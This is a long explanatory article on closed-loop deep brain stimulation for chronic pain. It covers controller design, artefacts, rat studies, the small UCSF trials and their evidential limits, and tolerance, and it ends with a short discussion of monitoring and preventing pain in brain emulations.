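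The controller can also adjust stimulation by time of day. Clinicians usually choose settings during the day, but the device also applies them at night, when the patient's needs and brain rhythms differ. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, report that beta power falls during sleep in people with Parkinson's disease, so a threshold that suits the day may be wrong at night. A device could use separate thresholds for day and night, or reduce the amplitude at bedtime. A schedule that ignores brain activity is still open-loop stimulation, so it cannot respond if pain worsens overnight, though it avoids the risk of misreading a sleep rhythm as pain relief.

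The best clinical comparison of threshold controllers comes from ADAPT-PD, a multicentre trial in Parkinson's disease. Marks and colleagues reported that patients had good control of their movement symptoms for 1.3 hours more each day with a two-threshold controller than with continuous stimulation. However, Fleeting and colleagues note that patients knew whether their stimulation was continuous or adaptive, so placebo may explain some of the gain. Parkinson's disease is also an easier case than chronic pain, because beta power is a well-studied biomarker and clinicians can see whether movement improves.

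### What the implant can compute

An implant has far less computing power than the computers on which researchers develop decoders. *Practical Closed-Loop Strategies for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Prosky, Cagle and colleagues, 2021) describes programming two Medtronic research devices for chronic pain, with three patients using each. Both devices can run a linear discriminant like the UCSF decoders and compare its score with a threshold. The older device, the Activa PC+S, allows one threshold, while the Summit RC+S allows two and so has three possible states, such as no, low or high stimulation.

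Prosky and colleagues recommend starting with one frequency band and one threshold. The UCSF decoders used many more inputs, so a controller that starts with one band may be less accurate than the decoder it is based on.

Ideally, the clinician would set the threshold by comparing the device's output with many pain ratings. But the ratings are sparse and the biomarker is imperfect, so clinicians often collect many hours of output and set the threshold at a percentile of it. A threshold at the 75th percentile, for example, should trigger stimulation about a quarter of the time. This method controls how much stimulation the patient gets but doesn't ensure that she gets it when she is in pain.

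### Averaging, delays and ramping

Three timing settings determine how quickly the device reacts. The onset duration is how long the score must stay above the threshold before stimulation starts, and the termination duration is how long it must stay below before stimulation stops. After each change, the device can ignore the score for a fixed blanking period.

On the RC+S, the clinician sets the onset duration as a number of consecutive readings. With one reading every 30 seconds, a count of ten gives five minutes. If the signal is noisy, a high count might make stimulation start very late and, once on, be equally slow to stop. For example, suppose high pain raises the score by one standard deviation of its random variation, and the threshold is halfway between the high-pain and low-pain averages. A single reading during high pain will be above the threshold 69% of the time, but ten independent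 readings in a row will all be above it only about 2% of the time (0.69¹⁰).

Prosky and colleagues suggest averaging the signal for longer and then requiring fewer readings. In the same example, the average of nine independent readings would be on the correct side of the threshold 93% of the time. Real readings taken close together resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller. Averaging for longer would also make the device slower to detect a sudden flare.

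The right delay also depends on how quickly stimulation works. Before turning on the controller, the UCSF team ran the stimulator continuously and asked patients when their pain began to fall, then turned it off and asked when the pain returned. If relief takes hours or days, as it can with the ACC, a device that turns on only once a flare begins will start too late to help with a short one.

The amplitude must also ramp up gradually to its target. If the ramp takes two seconds but the pain signal lasts only one, the stimulation reaches half its intended strength before it turns off. The ramp should therefore be shorter than both the onset and termination durations.

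### Artefacts and self-triggering

The brain signals that control these devices measure around one microvolt, according to Marks and colleagues, so a 3-volt stimulation pulse is about three million times larger. The pulse leaves an electrical trace in the recording, called an artefact, which can hide the biomarker or look like it. The problem is worst when the device records and stimulates through the same lead, but pulses can also contaminate recordings from other regions, even on the opposite side of the brain.

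Movement and the heartbeat also cause artefacts. Devices implanted on the left side of the chest are especially likely to pick up the heart's electrical activity.

The UCSF team recommends collecting the decoder's training data with the stimulator on but set to 0 milliamperes, because a closed-loop device returns to that state between periods of stimulation. The team found that recordings were noisier in this state than with the stimulator turned off completely, because the stimulation circuit was still active.

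Stimulation artefacts can also make a controller trigger itself. Suppose the device stimulates whenever the pain score is above 60, and a flare raises the score to 70. Stimulation would lower the score to 45, but if the artefact adds 30 points, the device records 75 and keeps stimulating indefinitely.

One solution is to add a second input that measures power near the stimulation frequency and has a negative weight. If it subtracts 30 points whenever the stimulator is on, the score in this example falls to 45 and stimulation stops. But the weight needs careful tuning. If the input subtracted 50 points, a patient whose underlying score was still 70 would get a total of 50, and stimulation would stop even though her pain had not changed. Clinicians can test a weight on stored recordings before using it in the patient.

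The RC+S can instead use its second threshold to turn stimulation off when the score is artificially high. This guarantees that stimulation stops after a set time, but if the pain continues, the patient gets repeated bursts of stimulation. Prosky and colleagues advise trying this before adding a second input.

### Battery, lost data and safety limits

Stimulating only when needed should make the battery last longer, but the saving may be small. Fleeting and colleagues report that adaptive stimulation in ADAPT-PD delivered 15% less electrical energy on average than continuous stimulation (p = 0.01). Marks and colleagues report savings of 15% with one threshold and 13% with two, and describe neither as statistically significant. These figures exclude the power used to record and analyse the signal, which Prosky and colleagues warn can cancel out the saving.

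Sending recordings continuously to an outside computer drains the implant's battery quickly, and the implant can store very little. The RNS System, a closed-loop device for epilepsy, holds up to 32 minutes of brain recordings, so important ones must be given priority to keep new data from overwriting them. It also keeps hourly counts of detected events for 28 days. With similar storage, a pain team would know how often the device had responded over the past month but would have lost almost all recordings of the brain activity that led to those responses.

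A controller also needs a rule for missing or corrupted readings. If it treated them as low pain, a recording fault would end the treatment. Marks and colleagues recommend a fallback mode, such as a fixed setting known to be safe, until the signal is reliable again.

Limits on the total dose protect the patient if a fault keeps the device stimulating. The RNS System delivers at most five rounds of stimulation for one detected event, then waits until the detection ends. Clinicians can also set a daily maximum. Similar limits would be especially important in the ACC, where strong stimulation has caused seizures.

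### False alarms and missed pain

A decoder that seems accurate can still trigger a lot of unnecessary stimulation if high pain is uncommon. Suppose a patient is in high pain 20% of the time, and the decoder has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The device stimulates during 80% of the high-pain time, which is 16% of the day, and during 20% of the low-pain time, which is another 16%. It is therefore on for 32% of the day, half of that when pain is low, and it still misses a fifth of the high-pain time.

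| Sensitivity | Specificity | Time stimulating | Share of stimulation during low pain | High-pain time missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% (7.7 hours a day) | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 95% | 20% (4.8 hours a day) | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 95% | 14% (3.4 hours a day) | 28% | 48% |

Raising specificity to 95% removes three-quarters of the false alarms, but doing so only by raising the threshold also lowers sensitivity. If the scores in high and low pain follow bell curves of equal width, the first decoder's sensitivity falls to about 52%, as in the last row. Matching the middle row's performance requires a better decoder, with an AUC of about 0.96. The first decoder's AUC is about 0.88, already slightly better than the best result for ordinary pain ratings in the four UCSF patients.

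Published accuracy figures can also be misleading because researchers often split pain ratings at the patient's median, which makes high pain much more common than in this example. If the patient were in high pain for half of the day, 80% of the first decoder's stimulation would come during high pain, instead of 50%.

Whether false alarms or missed pain matters more depends on the stimulation target. If the patient can't feel the stimulation and it carries little risk, a low threshold for triggering it makes sense. Unnecessary stimulation does more harm if it can cause seizures or if the patient becomes tolerant to it with use.

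Even the first decoder would cover 80% of the high-pain time, whereas stimulating at random for the same 32% of the day would cover only 32%. But this advantage matters only if the timing of stimulation affects relief. If each burst relieves pain for hours, regular bursts might work just as well without a decoder. Researchers can test this by comparing closed-loop stimulation with the same amount delivered at random times.

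### Closed-loop experiments in rats

Researchers at New York University have made this comparison in rats. In *A closed-loop brain-machine interface to modulate pain* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2021), their device detected the onset of pain from the firing of individual neurons in the ACC. It then stimulated the prelimbic prefrontal cortex, a region that can reduce pain in rats, using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light.

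The detector counted each neuron's spikes every 50 milliseconds. It assumed that a single hidden pain signal, z, drove all the neurons and changed gradually:

- zₖ = a·zₖ₋₁ + random noise
- log of each neuron's firing rate = c·zₖ + d

Here k numbers the time steps, a determines how much of the signal carries over to the next step, c is how strongly a neuron responds to the signal, and d sets the neuron's baseline firing. The software estimated z from the spikes and compared it with its baseline, the value before the painful stimulus. If z differed from that baseline by more than 1.65 standard deviations after allowing for uncertainty in the estimate, the device delivered five seconds of light at 20 pulses per second.

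The detector caught as many as 75% of heat pain episodes and about 60% of pinpricks, with few false detections. In most heat trials, it responded before the rat pulled its paw away. Rats withdrew their paws 40% more slowly with the device on, according to NYU Langone's *Results from an Animal Study Show That a Special Device Embedded into the Brain Can Both Pinpoint & Relieve Pain*. Triggering the light by hand worked about as well.

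Slower withdrawal could mean a weaker reflex rather than less pain, so the team also let the rats choose between two chambers. During training, the rats received pinpricks in both. The detector triggered the stimulation in one chamber, and the same amount came at random times in the other. The rats later preferred the chamber with triggered stimulation. They showed no preference when the team used a harmless touch instead of a pinprick, so triggered stimulation was probably not just pleasant in itself.

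The same test gave evidence of relief from chronic pain in rats with an inflamed paw and rats with a nerve injury. Neither group received a painful stimulus during training, yet both preferred the chamber in which the device responded to what it classified as spontaneous pain. The rats with an inflamed paw also licked it less during a ten-minute session.

Recordings of individual neurons are hard to maintain for long, so Sun, Zeng and colleagues switched to local field potentials in *A multi-region neural interface for analgesic delivery* (2022). They recorded from the ACC and the primary somatosensory cortex, which helps to locate a sensation, and looked for changes that occurred in both regions together. For heat pain, this method detected about 80% of stimuli with a false-positive rate below 10%. Using either region alone produced more false positives.

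The signals remained useful for three months, and a model trained on the first day still worked on the fifth. The team also replaced the light with electrical DBS, which doctors could use in people. Twelve rats with inflammation or nerve injury preferred DBS triggered by the detector to DBS at random times, and the team's tests showed no effect on movement. A more recent study, *Closed‐Loop Decoding and Intervention of Pain*, used theta activity to trigger cortical stimulation in rats with neuropathic pain. The stimulation raised their pain thresholds, and a new electrode material gave stable recordings for 28 days.

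The comparison with random stimulation is the strongest part of the New York experiments because it shows that the timing of stimulation mattered, not just the amount. But it doesn't prove that the detector responded only to pain. A pinprick is also more startling than a light touch, so the detector might have picked up arousal, and stimulation could have been more useful at those moments because of the arousal. The pain was also brief or came in short episodes, whereas pain that builds up over a day has no sharp onset for a controller to detect.

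### When the biomarker falls but the pain does not

In both New York studies, prefrontal stimulation weakened neuronal responses to painful stimuli in the ACC, one of the regions the detector relied on. The recordings alone therefore could not have shown that the rats felt less pain, but their behaviour also changed, which suggests that they did.

In a patient, stimulation might suppress the biomarker without relieving the pain. Suppose a decoder treats high alpha power in the insula as a sign of pain, and stimulation lowers alpha power directly. When the patient's pain reaches 8 out of 10, the device stimulates, alpha power falls and the decoder indicates low pain. The device stops until alpha power recovers, then starts again. Its log would show a series of flares that each ended within minutes, even though the patient's pain stayed at 8 all day. If the device controlled alpha power better,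 the log would make the treatment look even more effective.

Prosky and colleagues conclude that a biomarker identified without stimulation will not work reliably in a closed-loop device. Researchers building one have to collect pain ratings and recordings at every stimulation setting the controller will use, then check that the biomarker still tracks pain at each setting.

Brain signals also drift for other reasons. Fleeting and colleagues show recordings from a Parkinson's patient whose beta power fluctuated over 60 days and moved outside the chosen thresholds, so the device adjusted the stimulation wrongly. Nobody knows why the signal changed. Beta power generally takes about four weeks to settle after surgery. In one study of adaptive stimulation, the first eight patients needed an average of seven sessions to adjust their settings. Recalibrating a pain controller would probably take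 longer, because each adjustment needs a new set of pain ratings.

The patient's response to the device may change the signal too. *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface* used brain scans to decode pain from the insula and fed the result into a system designed to reduce it. When participants tried to influence the system, for example by increasing their brain activity, the insula signal became a less accurate measure of their pain, and the brain's own pain-control system became more active. Zhang, Yoshida and colleagues point out in *Endogenous controllability of closed-loop brain-machine interfaces for pain* that such changes could either strengthen or disrupt the signals a controller uses. Patients with an implant may not try to control it, but some will notice when it responds and start to expect relief.

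The most direct check is to ask for pain ratings at random times while the controller is running, without telling the patient whether stimulation is on. The team can then compare the average ratings in each state, as in this invented example:

| Decoder's estimate | Average rating, stimulation off | Average rating, stimulation on |
|---|---|---|
| Low pain | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| High pain | 7.8 | 7.9 |

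Pain ratings differ by 3.7 points between the decoder's high-pain and low-pain categories when stimulation is off, but by only 0.7 when it is on, so the decoder largely stops tracking pain during stimulation. The team would miss this if it asked for ratings only when the device detected high pain. A button for reporting bad pain would also help, because any press while the decoder indicated low pain could be a missed detection.

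Another check is to turn off the controller and stimulation for unannounced periods while the implant keeps recording. If the biomarker rises but the patient's pain rating stays the same, stimulation was probably changing the signal without relieving the pain. These periods must be long enough for any relief to wear off. Researchers should also track outcomes that the decoder does not use, such as sleep, physical activity and painkiller use.

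If the whole signal has become stronger or weaker but still rises with pain, a new threshold may fix the problem. If pain ratings no longer differ between high and low decoder scores, no threshold will help, and the team has to find another biomarker or return to fixed stimulation settings.

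## Testing closed-loop stimulation in patients

The UCSF team has tested closed-loop DBS for chronic pain in two small trials. In the first, which began in 2017, all four patients had leads in the ACC and the orbitofrontal cortex. In the second, personalised trial, surgeons placed each patient's leads at sites that had done well during a ten-day hospital search. The team released this trial's results in August 2025 as a preprint, *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, which does not seem to have appeared in a journal since. Leriche and colleagues, several of whom worked on the trial, still cited the preprint in July 2026.

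### Six patients, five implants

To enter the personalised trial, patients needed at least two years of severe pain, an average rating above 6 out of 10, and no success with at least two kinds of drug. Shirvalkar and colleagues also required the pain to vary by at least 3 points. A decoder can't learn to separate high pain from low pain in someone who always rates it 8, but this rule means the results may not apply to people whose pain never eases.

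Three of the six patients had pain after a stroke, one had nerve damage from chemotherapy, one had a spinal cord injury and one had complex regional pain syndrome. These details come from Oman Observer's *Treating chronic pain is hard. An experimental approach shows promise* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. One of the stroke patients got little relief during the hospital search and left the trial. The other five received permanent implants.

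The researchers then had to build a decoder for each patient. Lindell reports in *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* that this recording stage took six months. Edward Mowery, the patient with complex regional pain syndrome, needed about a year before his biomarkers triggered the stimulator reliably. Patients first used closed-loop stimulation open-label, then entered a double-blind crossover between it and sham stimulation. The researchers followed them for 22 months on average, and for up to 3.5 years.

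The five patients had quite different treatments. Their devices stimulated for between 7% and 55% of the time, or 1.7 to 13.2 hours a day, and adjusted for sleep. If each patient slept for eight hours with the stimulator off, the patient at the top of the range received stimulation for about 83% of the waking day (13.2 ÷ 16), which is not far from continuous, and the patient at the bottom received it for about 11%.

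### Results and complications

The two press accounts agree that closed-loop stimulation did better than sham, but they disagree about the details:

| | Oman Observer | Lindell |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in pain with real stimulation | About 60% | 50% |
| Pain with sham | Almost no benefit | Pain increased |
| What sham consisted of | Inactive stimulation | Stimulation outside the ideal site |
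| Walking | Patients said they could walk more | Steps up 18%, against 1% with sham |

In the preprint's abstract, the team writes only that closed-loop DBS was superior to sham, without giving the size of the effect or defining sham, so both disagreements remain open. The two averages may refer to different pain measures or different periods. They may also cover different patients, since a 60% average in five patients becomes 50% if the sixth is counted as unchanged. That match could easily be a coincidence, but it shows how much one patient can change the average in a group this small.

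In the registry entry, Shirvalkar and colleagues define the sham condition as inactive DBS with the implant still recording, which supports the Oman Observer's account. But a registry entry describes a plan, and the team may have changed it. Lindell's description might also refer to a different stage of the study, such as the hospital tests.

If the sham treatment delivered no current, the trial shows whether stimulation helped these patients. If it delivered current to another site, the trial also shows whether the site matters, which would be a more interesting result. But stimulating the wrong site might itself worsen pain, and the difference between real and sham treatment would then exaggerate the benefit.

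Patients also reported that their mood was better and that pain interfered less with sleep and daily activities during real stimulation than during sham. One woman who had hardly left her home was able to travel and attend a family wedding. After the trial, two patients stopped taking all pain medication, including opioids, and two more, including Mowery, reduced their doses substantially, so extra medication can't explain their lasting relief. However, opioids change some of the brain rhythms that decoders use, so a decoder trained while a patient was taking morphine may need retraining once she stops.

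The surgery was risky, and three of the six patients had complications. One developed an infection, and surgeons had to remove the device on one side of her brain. Another had speech problems that took several months to resolve. The third, Mowery, had a brief seizure during the hospital search. Lindell reports two serious events due to surgery and none due to stimulation. According to the Oman Observer, the researchers said that stimulation caused no adverse effects. This broader claim is harder to accept without an explanation of Mowery's seizure, which happened during the stage when clinicians were test-stimulating many sites.

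### How much can five patients show?

If stimulation had no effect, each patient would be equally likely to do better on real treatment or on sham, and the chance that all five would do better on real treatment would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Researchers normally also count the equally extreme result in the other direction, which doubles the chance to about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. So if each patient is counted as one observation, even all five doing better on real treatment would be only moderate evidence that stimulation works.

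The team can get stronger evidence by switching each patient between real and sham stimulation several times. Ten switches in Mowery would provide good evidence about Mowery but little about the next patient, who might have a different disease and would certainly have a different decoder. Andre Machado, who led the Cleveland trial in post-stroke pain, similarly told the New York Times that with so few patients and so many conditions, it is hard to judge how consistent the effect is.

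Imperfect blinding is a bigger worry than chance. The patients had already used closed-loop stimulation unblinded, so they knew how it felt when it worked. Mowery describes feeling the pain appear in his foot and then go away. Someone used to that would soon notice if the pain stayed, conclude that he was on sham, and perhaps feel worse as a result. Researchers can't fully prevent this, because patients can use the pain relief itself to guess which treatment they are getting.

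The weak response to sham also fits this explanation. Placebo relief is common after brain surgery, and in Marchand's small trial of thalamic stimulation, pain intensity improved only with placebo. Either the UCSF patients were unusually resistant to placebo or some recognised the sham periods. The researchers could ask patients after each period which treatment they thought they had received, then check whether real stimulation also helped those who guessed wrong.

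Step counts don't depend on how a patient uses a rating scale, so the increase makes it less likely that patients merely gave more favourable answers. For someone who normally walks 4,000 steps a day, an 18% increase is 720 more steps. But people also walk more when they are in a better mood or expect to feel well, so step counts don't measure pain alone. And because the average comes from only five people, one patient who became much more active could account for most of the increase.

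The 3.5 years of benefit, which attracted attention, is the weakest part of the result because it is the longest follow-up, not the average, and most of that time lay outside the blinded comparison. It does show that at least one patient continued to report relief, which is encouraging because relief often faded in the older series.

### Three claims in one treatment

The UCSF treatment combines stimulation, a personally chosen site and a device that responds to pain. A patient who improves may have needed only the first of these. Each claim requires its own comparison:

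| Claim | Comparison needed | Made in the personalised trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation relieves pain | Real against inactive stimulation, with the same leads | Yes, if sham was inactive |
| A personal site works better | Personal site against standard site, on the same schedule | No |
| Responding to pain works better | Closed-loop stimulation against the same amount given without regard to the biomarker | No |

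Machado objected that the researchers had not compared their method with stimulation that runs continuously, at regular intervals or at random. Those simpler methods might have helped the same patients. Prasad Shirvalkar, who led the trial, largely agreed. He said the trial showed that personalised stimulation was possible and could help people, "but it's not proof that it's necessary".

This fairly separates what the trial established from what it did not. Showing that the complete system could work was a reasonable first aim, since nobody knew whether a decoder could run a pain stimulator at home for months. But the preprint's conclusion that precision DBS with individual targets and closed-loop delivery is feasible is easy to misread as evidence that these features caused the pain relief.

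Mowery can set his stimulator to a fixed pattern, but he says it usually works better when it responds to his pain signals. Because he knows which mode he is using and spent years helping to develop one of them, this informal comparison is a good reason to run a blinded test but can't replace one.

The team had planned such a test. The registry entry describes a crossover of closed-loop stimulation against "open-loop DBS or sham". A copy on the website Syfrah adds that the sham test would be followed by a randomised comparison with open-loop DBS, in which patients would not know which type of stimulation they were getting. It is unclear whether the trial will still include this comparison. The registry entry lists the trial as enrolling, with a target of 12 patients, but UCSF's own trial page lists about six participants and says the trial is no longer recruiting. Shirvalkar says more studies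 are planned.

### The earlier trial and open-loop stimulation

The 2017 trial did include a comparison with open-loop stimulation. UCSF's *Deep brain stimulation (DBS) in patients with refractory chronic neuropathic pain* (2019), its protocol, sets out three phases:

1. For about six months, patients recorded brain activity and rated their pain with the stimulator off, so that the researchers could look for biomarkers.
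2. Clinicians adjusted the stimulation daily for up to two weeks. Patients then went home with closed-loop stimulation, which the researchers turned on and off for three-week periods in random order. This phase was due to last another six months.
3. Patients compared open-loop with closed-loop stimulation at home without knowing which they had.

During sham treatment in this trial, the implant continued to record but did not stimulate. Only the patients were blinded. The researchers expected closed-loop stimulation to work better because it would be delivered at the right time and cause fewer side effects, though they wrote only that it "may be more effective".

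The protocol also included a modern version of the old naloxone experiments that tested whether stimulation works through the body's own opioids. In the clinic, patients who were not taking opioids would receive either naloxone or saline, with the stimulator on and off, and neither they nor the team would know which they had received. The researchers also planned to measure the temperatures at which heat and cold began to hurt at each visit.

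The team planned to enrol ten patients but stopped at four, according to the registry record, *Closed-loop Deep Brain Stimulation to Treat Refractory Neuropathic Pain* (2017), where it posted results in November 2023. The main journal article on these four patients covers how their pain was decoded and not which kind of stimulation relieved it. Four patients were too few to show which method was better, because even if the two were equally good, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that all four patients would favour the same one. Nearly two years after the results were posted, Shirvalkar still did not claim that closed-loop stimulation was necessary.

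Another limitation of comparing closed-loop with continuous stimulation is that they differ in amount as well as timing. If a closed-loop device is on for 30% of the day and works better than a continuous one, the patient may simply have needed less stimulation. Researchers can separate the two effects by adding a replay condition, in which the device repeats the bursts from an earlier closed-loop week regardless of the patient's current pain. The amount of stimulation is the same, so if replay works as well as closed-loop stimulation, the decoder adds no benefit.

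The replay must also start at a different time of day. Many patients' pain follows a daily cycle, so stimulation bursts recorded one afternoon might match the patient's pain fairly well on another afternoon. Comparing a replay at the original hours with one shifted by, for example, nine hours would show whether a fixed schedule could replace the decoder.

A trial with two three-week periods of each of four conditions (closed-loop, replay, continuous and sham) would take 24 weeks, about as long as the second phase of the 2017 trial. Patients who already have the implants could take part without another operation. Testing whether a personal site beats a standard one requires an extra lead in each patient. The missing comparison between closed-loop and open-loop stimulation would therefore be easier to make than the comparison between sites, although the periods would need to be longer if relief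 builds up or fades slowly.

### Direct comparisons in other treatments

Practical Neurology's *Closed-Loop Spinal Cord Stimulator Effective for Treatment of Chronic Pain* describes a trial that randomly assigned 134 people with back and leg pain to open-loop or closed-loop spinal cord stimulation. More than half of the closed-loop group had at least 80% less pain. But *Closed-loop SCS and sensing* (2026) explains that these devices only keep the dose steady as the spinal cord moves relative to the lead. Their success is therefore not evidence that a pain decoder would work. The trial does show that a randomized comparison is possible when a treatment is simple enough to give to more than a hundred people.

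The Parkinson's trial ADAPT-PD enrolled 68 patients. In its full report, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, 91% of those on a two-threshold controller and 79% of those on a one-threshold controller met the performance goal. The researchers set the threshold for success afterwards, and the patients knew which treatment they received, so a pain trial should not copy this design.

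A smaller Parkinson's study at UCSF is a better model. New Atlas' *Brain pacemaker could help Parkinson's patients walk again* reports that five people tried conventional DBS and an adaptive version that follows their steps, at home and without knowing which was on. Those who completed the study chose to stay on the adaptive version for more than a year. The personalised pain trial also had five patients, so small size alone doesn't explain why no comparison of this kind has been published for them.

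### Why relief fades

Closed-loop stimulation could be useful even if it doesn't relieve pain better in the short term. Shirvalkar suggests that with continuous stimulation "the brain might adapt and learn to ignore it", whereas a device that stimulates only during high pain might keep working for years. The team has made this argument since its earliest proposals, and both trials included plans to study tolerance.

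This loss of relief under continued stimulation has at least four possible causes:

- **Adaptation.** Neurons may respond less to pulses they receive all day, or other pathways may take over the pain signal that stimulation had disrupted.
- **Disease progression.** The nerve damage or other illness may get worse, so the same stimulation has more pain to overcome.
- **Fading placebo.** Part of the early relief may have come from hope and attention, which decline as clinic visits become routine.
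- **Changes at the electrode.** The lead may move, or the tissue around it may change so that less current gets through.

When a stimulator delivers a fixed voltage, a rise in tissue resistance reduces the current, which is easy to overlook because the programmer still shows the same setting. At 3 volts, for example, a rise from 1,000 to 1,500 ohms cuts the current from 3 milliamperes to 2. Devices that hold the current constant avoid this problem. Stimulation can itself affect resistance. Leriche and colleagues cite a study of four epilepsy patients in whom resistance rose over hours to days after clinicians turned off thalamic stimulation, but only at the contacts that had been delivering pulses.

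A pain diary can't distinguish these causes. In an invented example, a patient rated her pain at 8 before surgery. Three months later she rates it 4 on real stimulation and 6 on sham. After two years her rating on real stimulation has risen to 6. A second blinded comparison could give different results depending on the cause:

| Cause of the change | Real stimulation | Sham | What else would point to it |
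|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 6 | 6 | Relief returns after a break from stimulation |
| Change at the electrode | 6 | 6 | Relief returns when clinicians restore the current |
| Disease progression | 6 | 8 | New symptoms, or changes on examination |
| Fading placebo | 6 | 8 | No sign that the disease is worse |

Stimulation has stopped working in the first two rows, but in the last two it still lowers her pain by 2 points, as it did at the start. Removing the device in those cases would take away an effective treatment. Most of the older series followed patients only with the stimulator on, which is not enough to distinguish these cases.

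### Does intermittent stimulation prevent tolerance?

Some early observations support the idea. *Electromagnetic neuromodulation for chronic pain* reviews reports from the first decades of DBS in which intermittent stimulation seemed to work better than continuous stimulation, which lost its effect and may have made patients tolerant to opioid drugs. Surgeons made these observations without blinding or random assignment. Tolerance may also have led to heavy use, rather than the reverse, if patients turned their stimulators on for longer as their relief faded.

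A more recent case shows how difficult it is to interpret results from a single patient. *Dual-Target SPG-Mandibular Neuromodulation for Post-Radiation Painful Trigeminal Neuropathy* describes a patient with facial pain who was treated by stimulating nerves outside the brain. Pain fell by 90% at first but began to return after three years. Clinicians then switched the device from continuous stimulation to 30 seconds on and 90 seconds off, and at seven years the patient's pain was 2 to 3 out of 10. But the patient had also gone back to gabapentin, an antidepressant and medical cannabis, so the new schedule may not have helped.

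Tolerance is not inevitable with ordinary DBS either. *Long-term outcomes of nucleus accumbens/anterior limb of the internal capsule* followed 30 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who were stimulated in much the same region as the Cleveland pain patients. Of the 15 who had responded after a year, 14 were still responding at their latest follow-up, 3 to 21 years after surgery. Another eight responded only after the first year. Pain may differ in this respect, but these results are evidence against a general rule that the brain learns to ignore constant pulses.

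A closed-loop device could make tolerance worse. If each burst relieves less pain than before, the decoder will detect high pain for longer and the device will stimulate more. If tolerance depends on the total amount of stimulation, the extra bursts will speed it up. A patient's pain rating might stay level for months while her stimulation time rose from 15% to 50% of the day. The team should report monthly stimulation time along with pain. A steady rise would be an early warning of tolerance, although drift in the biomarker could also cause it.

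The personalised trial can't show whether closed-loop stimulation prevents tolerance, since no patient had continuous stimulation for comparison. The relief may have lasted because of the timing, the choice of site, or luck. In Young and Chambi's group, 12 of 45 patients became tolerant within a year. At that rate, five patients would all keep their relief for a year about 21% of the time (0.733⁵). The UCSF researchers call for longer follow-up to check for late tolerance.

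A direct test would randomly assign patients to continuous or closed-loop stimulation at comparable sites and follow them for at least two years. A crossover would be a poor design because a patient who became tolerant during a year of continuous stimulation might still be tolerant after switching. Short blinded sham periods every six months would show whether any loss of relief occurred because the stimulation had become less effective. A third group receiving regular, untriggered bursts would show whether rest periods alone are enough to prevent tolerance.

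Such a trial would be large for this field. If 30% of patients became tolerant on continuous stimulation and 10% on closed-loop stimulation, researchers would need about 60 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twenty times as many people as have received implants in UCSF's personalised trial.

### Cost and access

Each of the five patients who received an implant in the personalised trial had two brain operations and ten days of hospital testing, and specialists spent months building and adjusting each patient's decoder. At the UCSF team's 2020 prices for a seven-day hospital trial and an implant, six trials and five implants would cost $654,000, or about $131,000 for each patient who received a device. These figures exclude the three extra days in hospital, the decoder and any treatment of complications.

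Outside experts told the New York Times that many patients may never have access to the treatment unless it becomes simpler. About 50 million American adults have chronic pain, which substantially limits the lives of roughly a third of them. If one in a thousand of those people needed brain stimulation, that would be about 17,000 patients, and few hospitals could spend a year adjusting each one's device. Alexander Green, who helped lead the Oxford programme, thinks the approach has potential but says nobody yet knows how much.

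Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon and a senior author of the preprint, says the devices and procedures may eventually become as accessible as heart pacemakers. He also hopes pain biomarkers will help researchers develop drugs and less invasive kinds of stimulation. Such advances could justify an expensive study in a few people even if the implant never becomes common.

Researchers have not yet made the comparisons that would show how much the treatment can be simplified. Patients could skip the hospital search and the first operation if a standard site works as well as one chosen for each patient. If a fixed schedule works as well as a closed loop, they could use an ordinary DBS generator without a decoder, and people whose pain varies too little to train one could also be treated.

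## Monitoring and suppressing pain in a brain emulation

An emulation of a patient with chronic pain might be in pain too, and so might an emulation of a laboratory mouse. Its developers could leave out the parts of the brain that seem to produce pain, much as surgeons once cut them. Or they could emulate the whole brain, monitor it for signs of pain and intervene when they appear. The second approach resembles closed-loop DBS, which is the closest thing to a practical trial of it. But nobody has reported trying to relieve pain in an emulation, so any lessons from patients are inferences.

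### Who has proposed it

Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), one of the first long discussions of how people should treat emulations, proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes his view that the safest course is to assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system". If a mouse would need a painkiller after an operation, an emulated mouse should get one after the same operation.

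In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggested "virtual painkillers or leaving out pain systems" as ways to spare emulated animals pain. He also proposed virtual painkillers for virtual mice in a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*. A virtual painkiller would presumably change the model as a drug changes a brain, for instance by activating its opioid receptors. Researchers could give it on a schedule, as vets often do with painkillers, without monitoring anything.

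The idea of continuous monitoring comes from *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), in which the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad consider monitoring an emulation and blocking the states associated with pain. Under their general strategy, which they call Access, Monitor, Prevent, developers would create only digital minds whose experiences they can know about, monitor the minds' internal states, and prevent any state that accompanies suffering in humans. Those states include reports and behaviour as well as whatever patterns of brain activity neuroscientists learn to recognise.

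The first part needs an argument, because a computer's reports of pain don't prove that it feels any. Bradley and Saad use a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which scientists replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, until her whole brain is digital. If her experience were very different at the end, it must have changed noticeably at some step. Scientists could then undo and repeat that step, and her experience would change each time. But because the chips do the same job as the neurons, she would keep saying that nothing had changed. Bradley and Saad find it implausible that a rational person could miss such large changes in her own experience. They conclude that if the digital brain is conscious at all, its experiences are similar to hers.

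Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on neural hardware. If it does, an emulation would feel nothing and monitoring it would be wasted effort, but that is a much smaller mistake than failing to monitor an emulation that does suffer.

Bradley and Saad give two reasons not to delete a supposed pain centre from an emulation. The first is that the emulation would function worse. People born unable to feel pain injure themselves repeatedly and tend to die young. The second is that the argument from gradual replacement covers only digital brains that work like a human one. Once developers remove a part, they lose their grounds for judging what the emulation feels, including whether the deletion stopped its pain.

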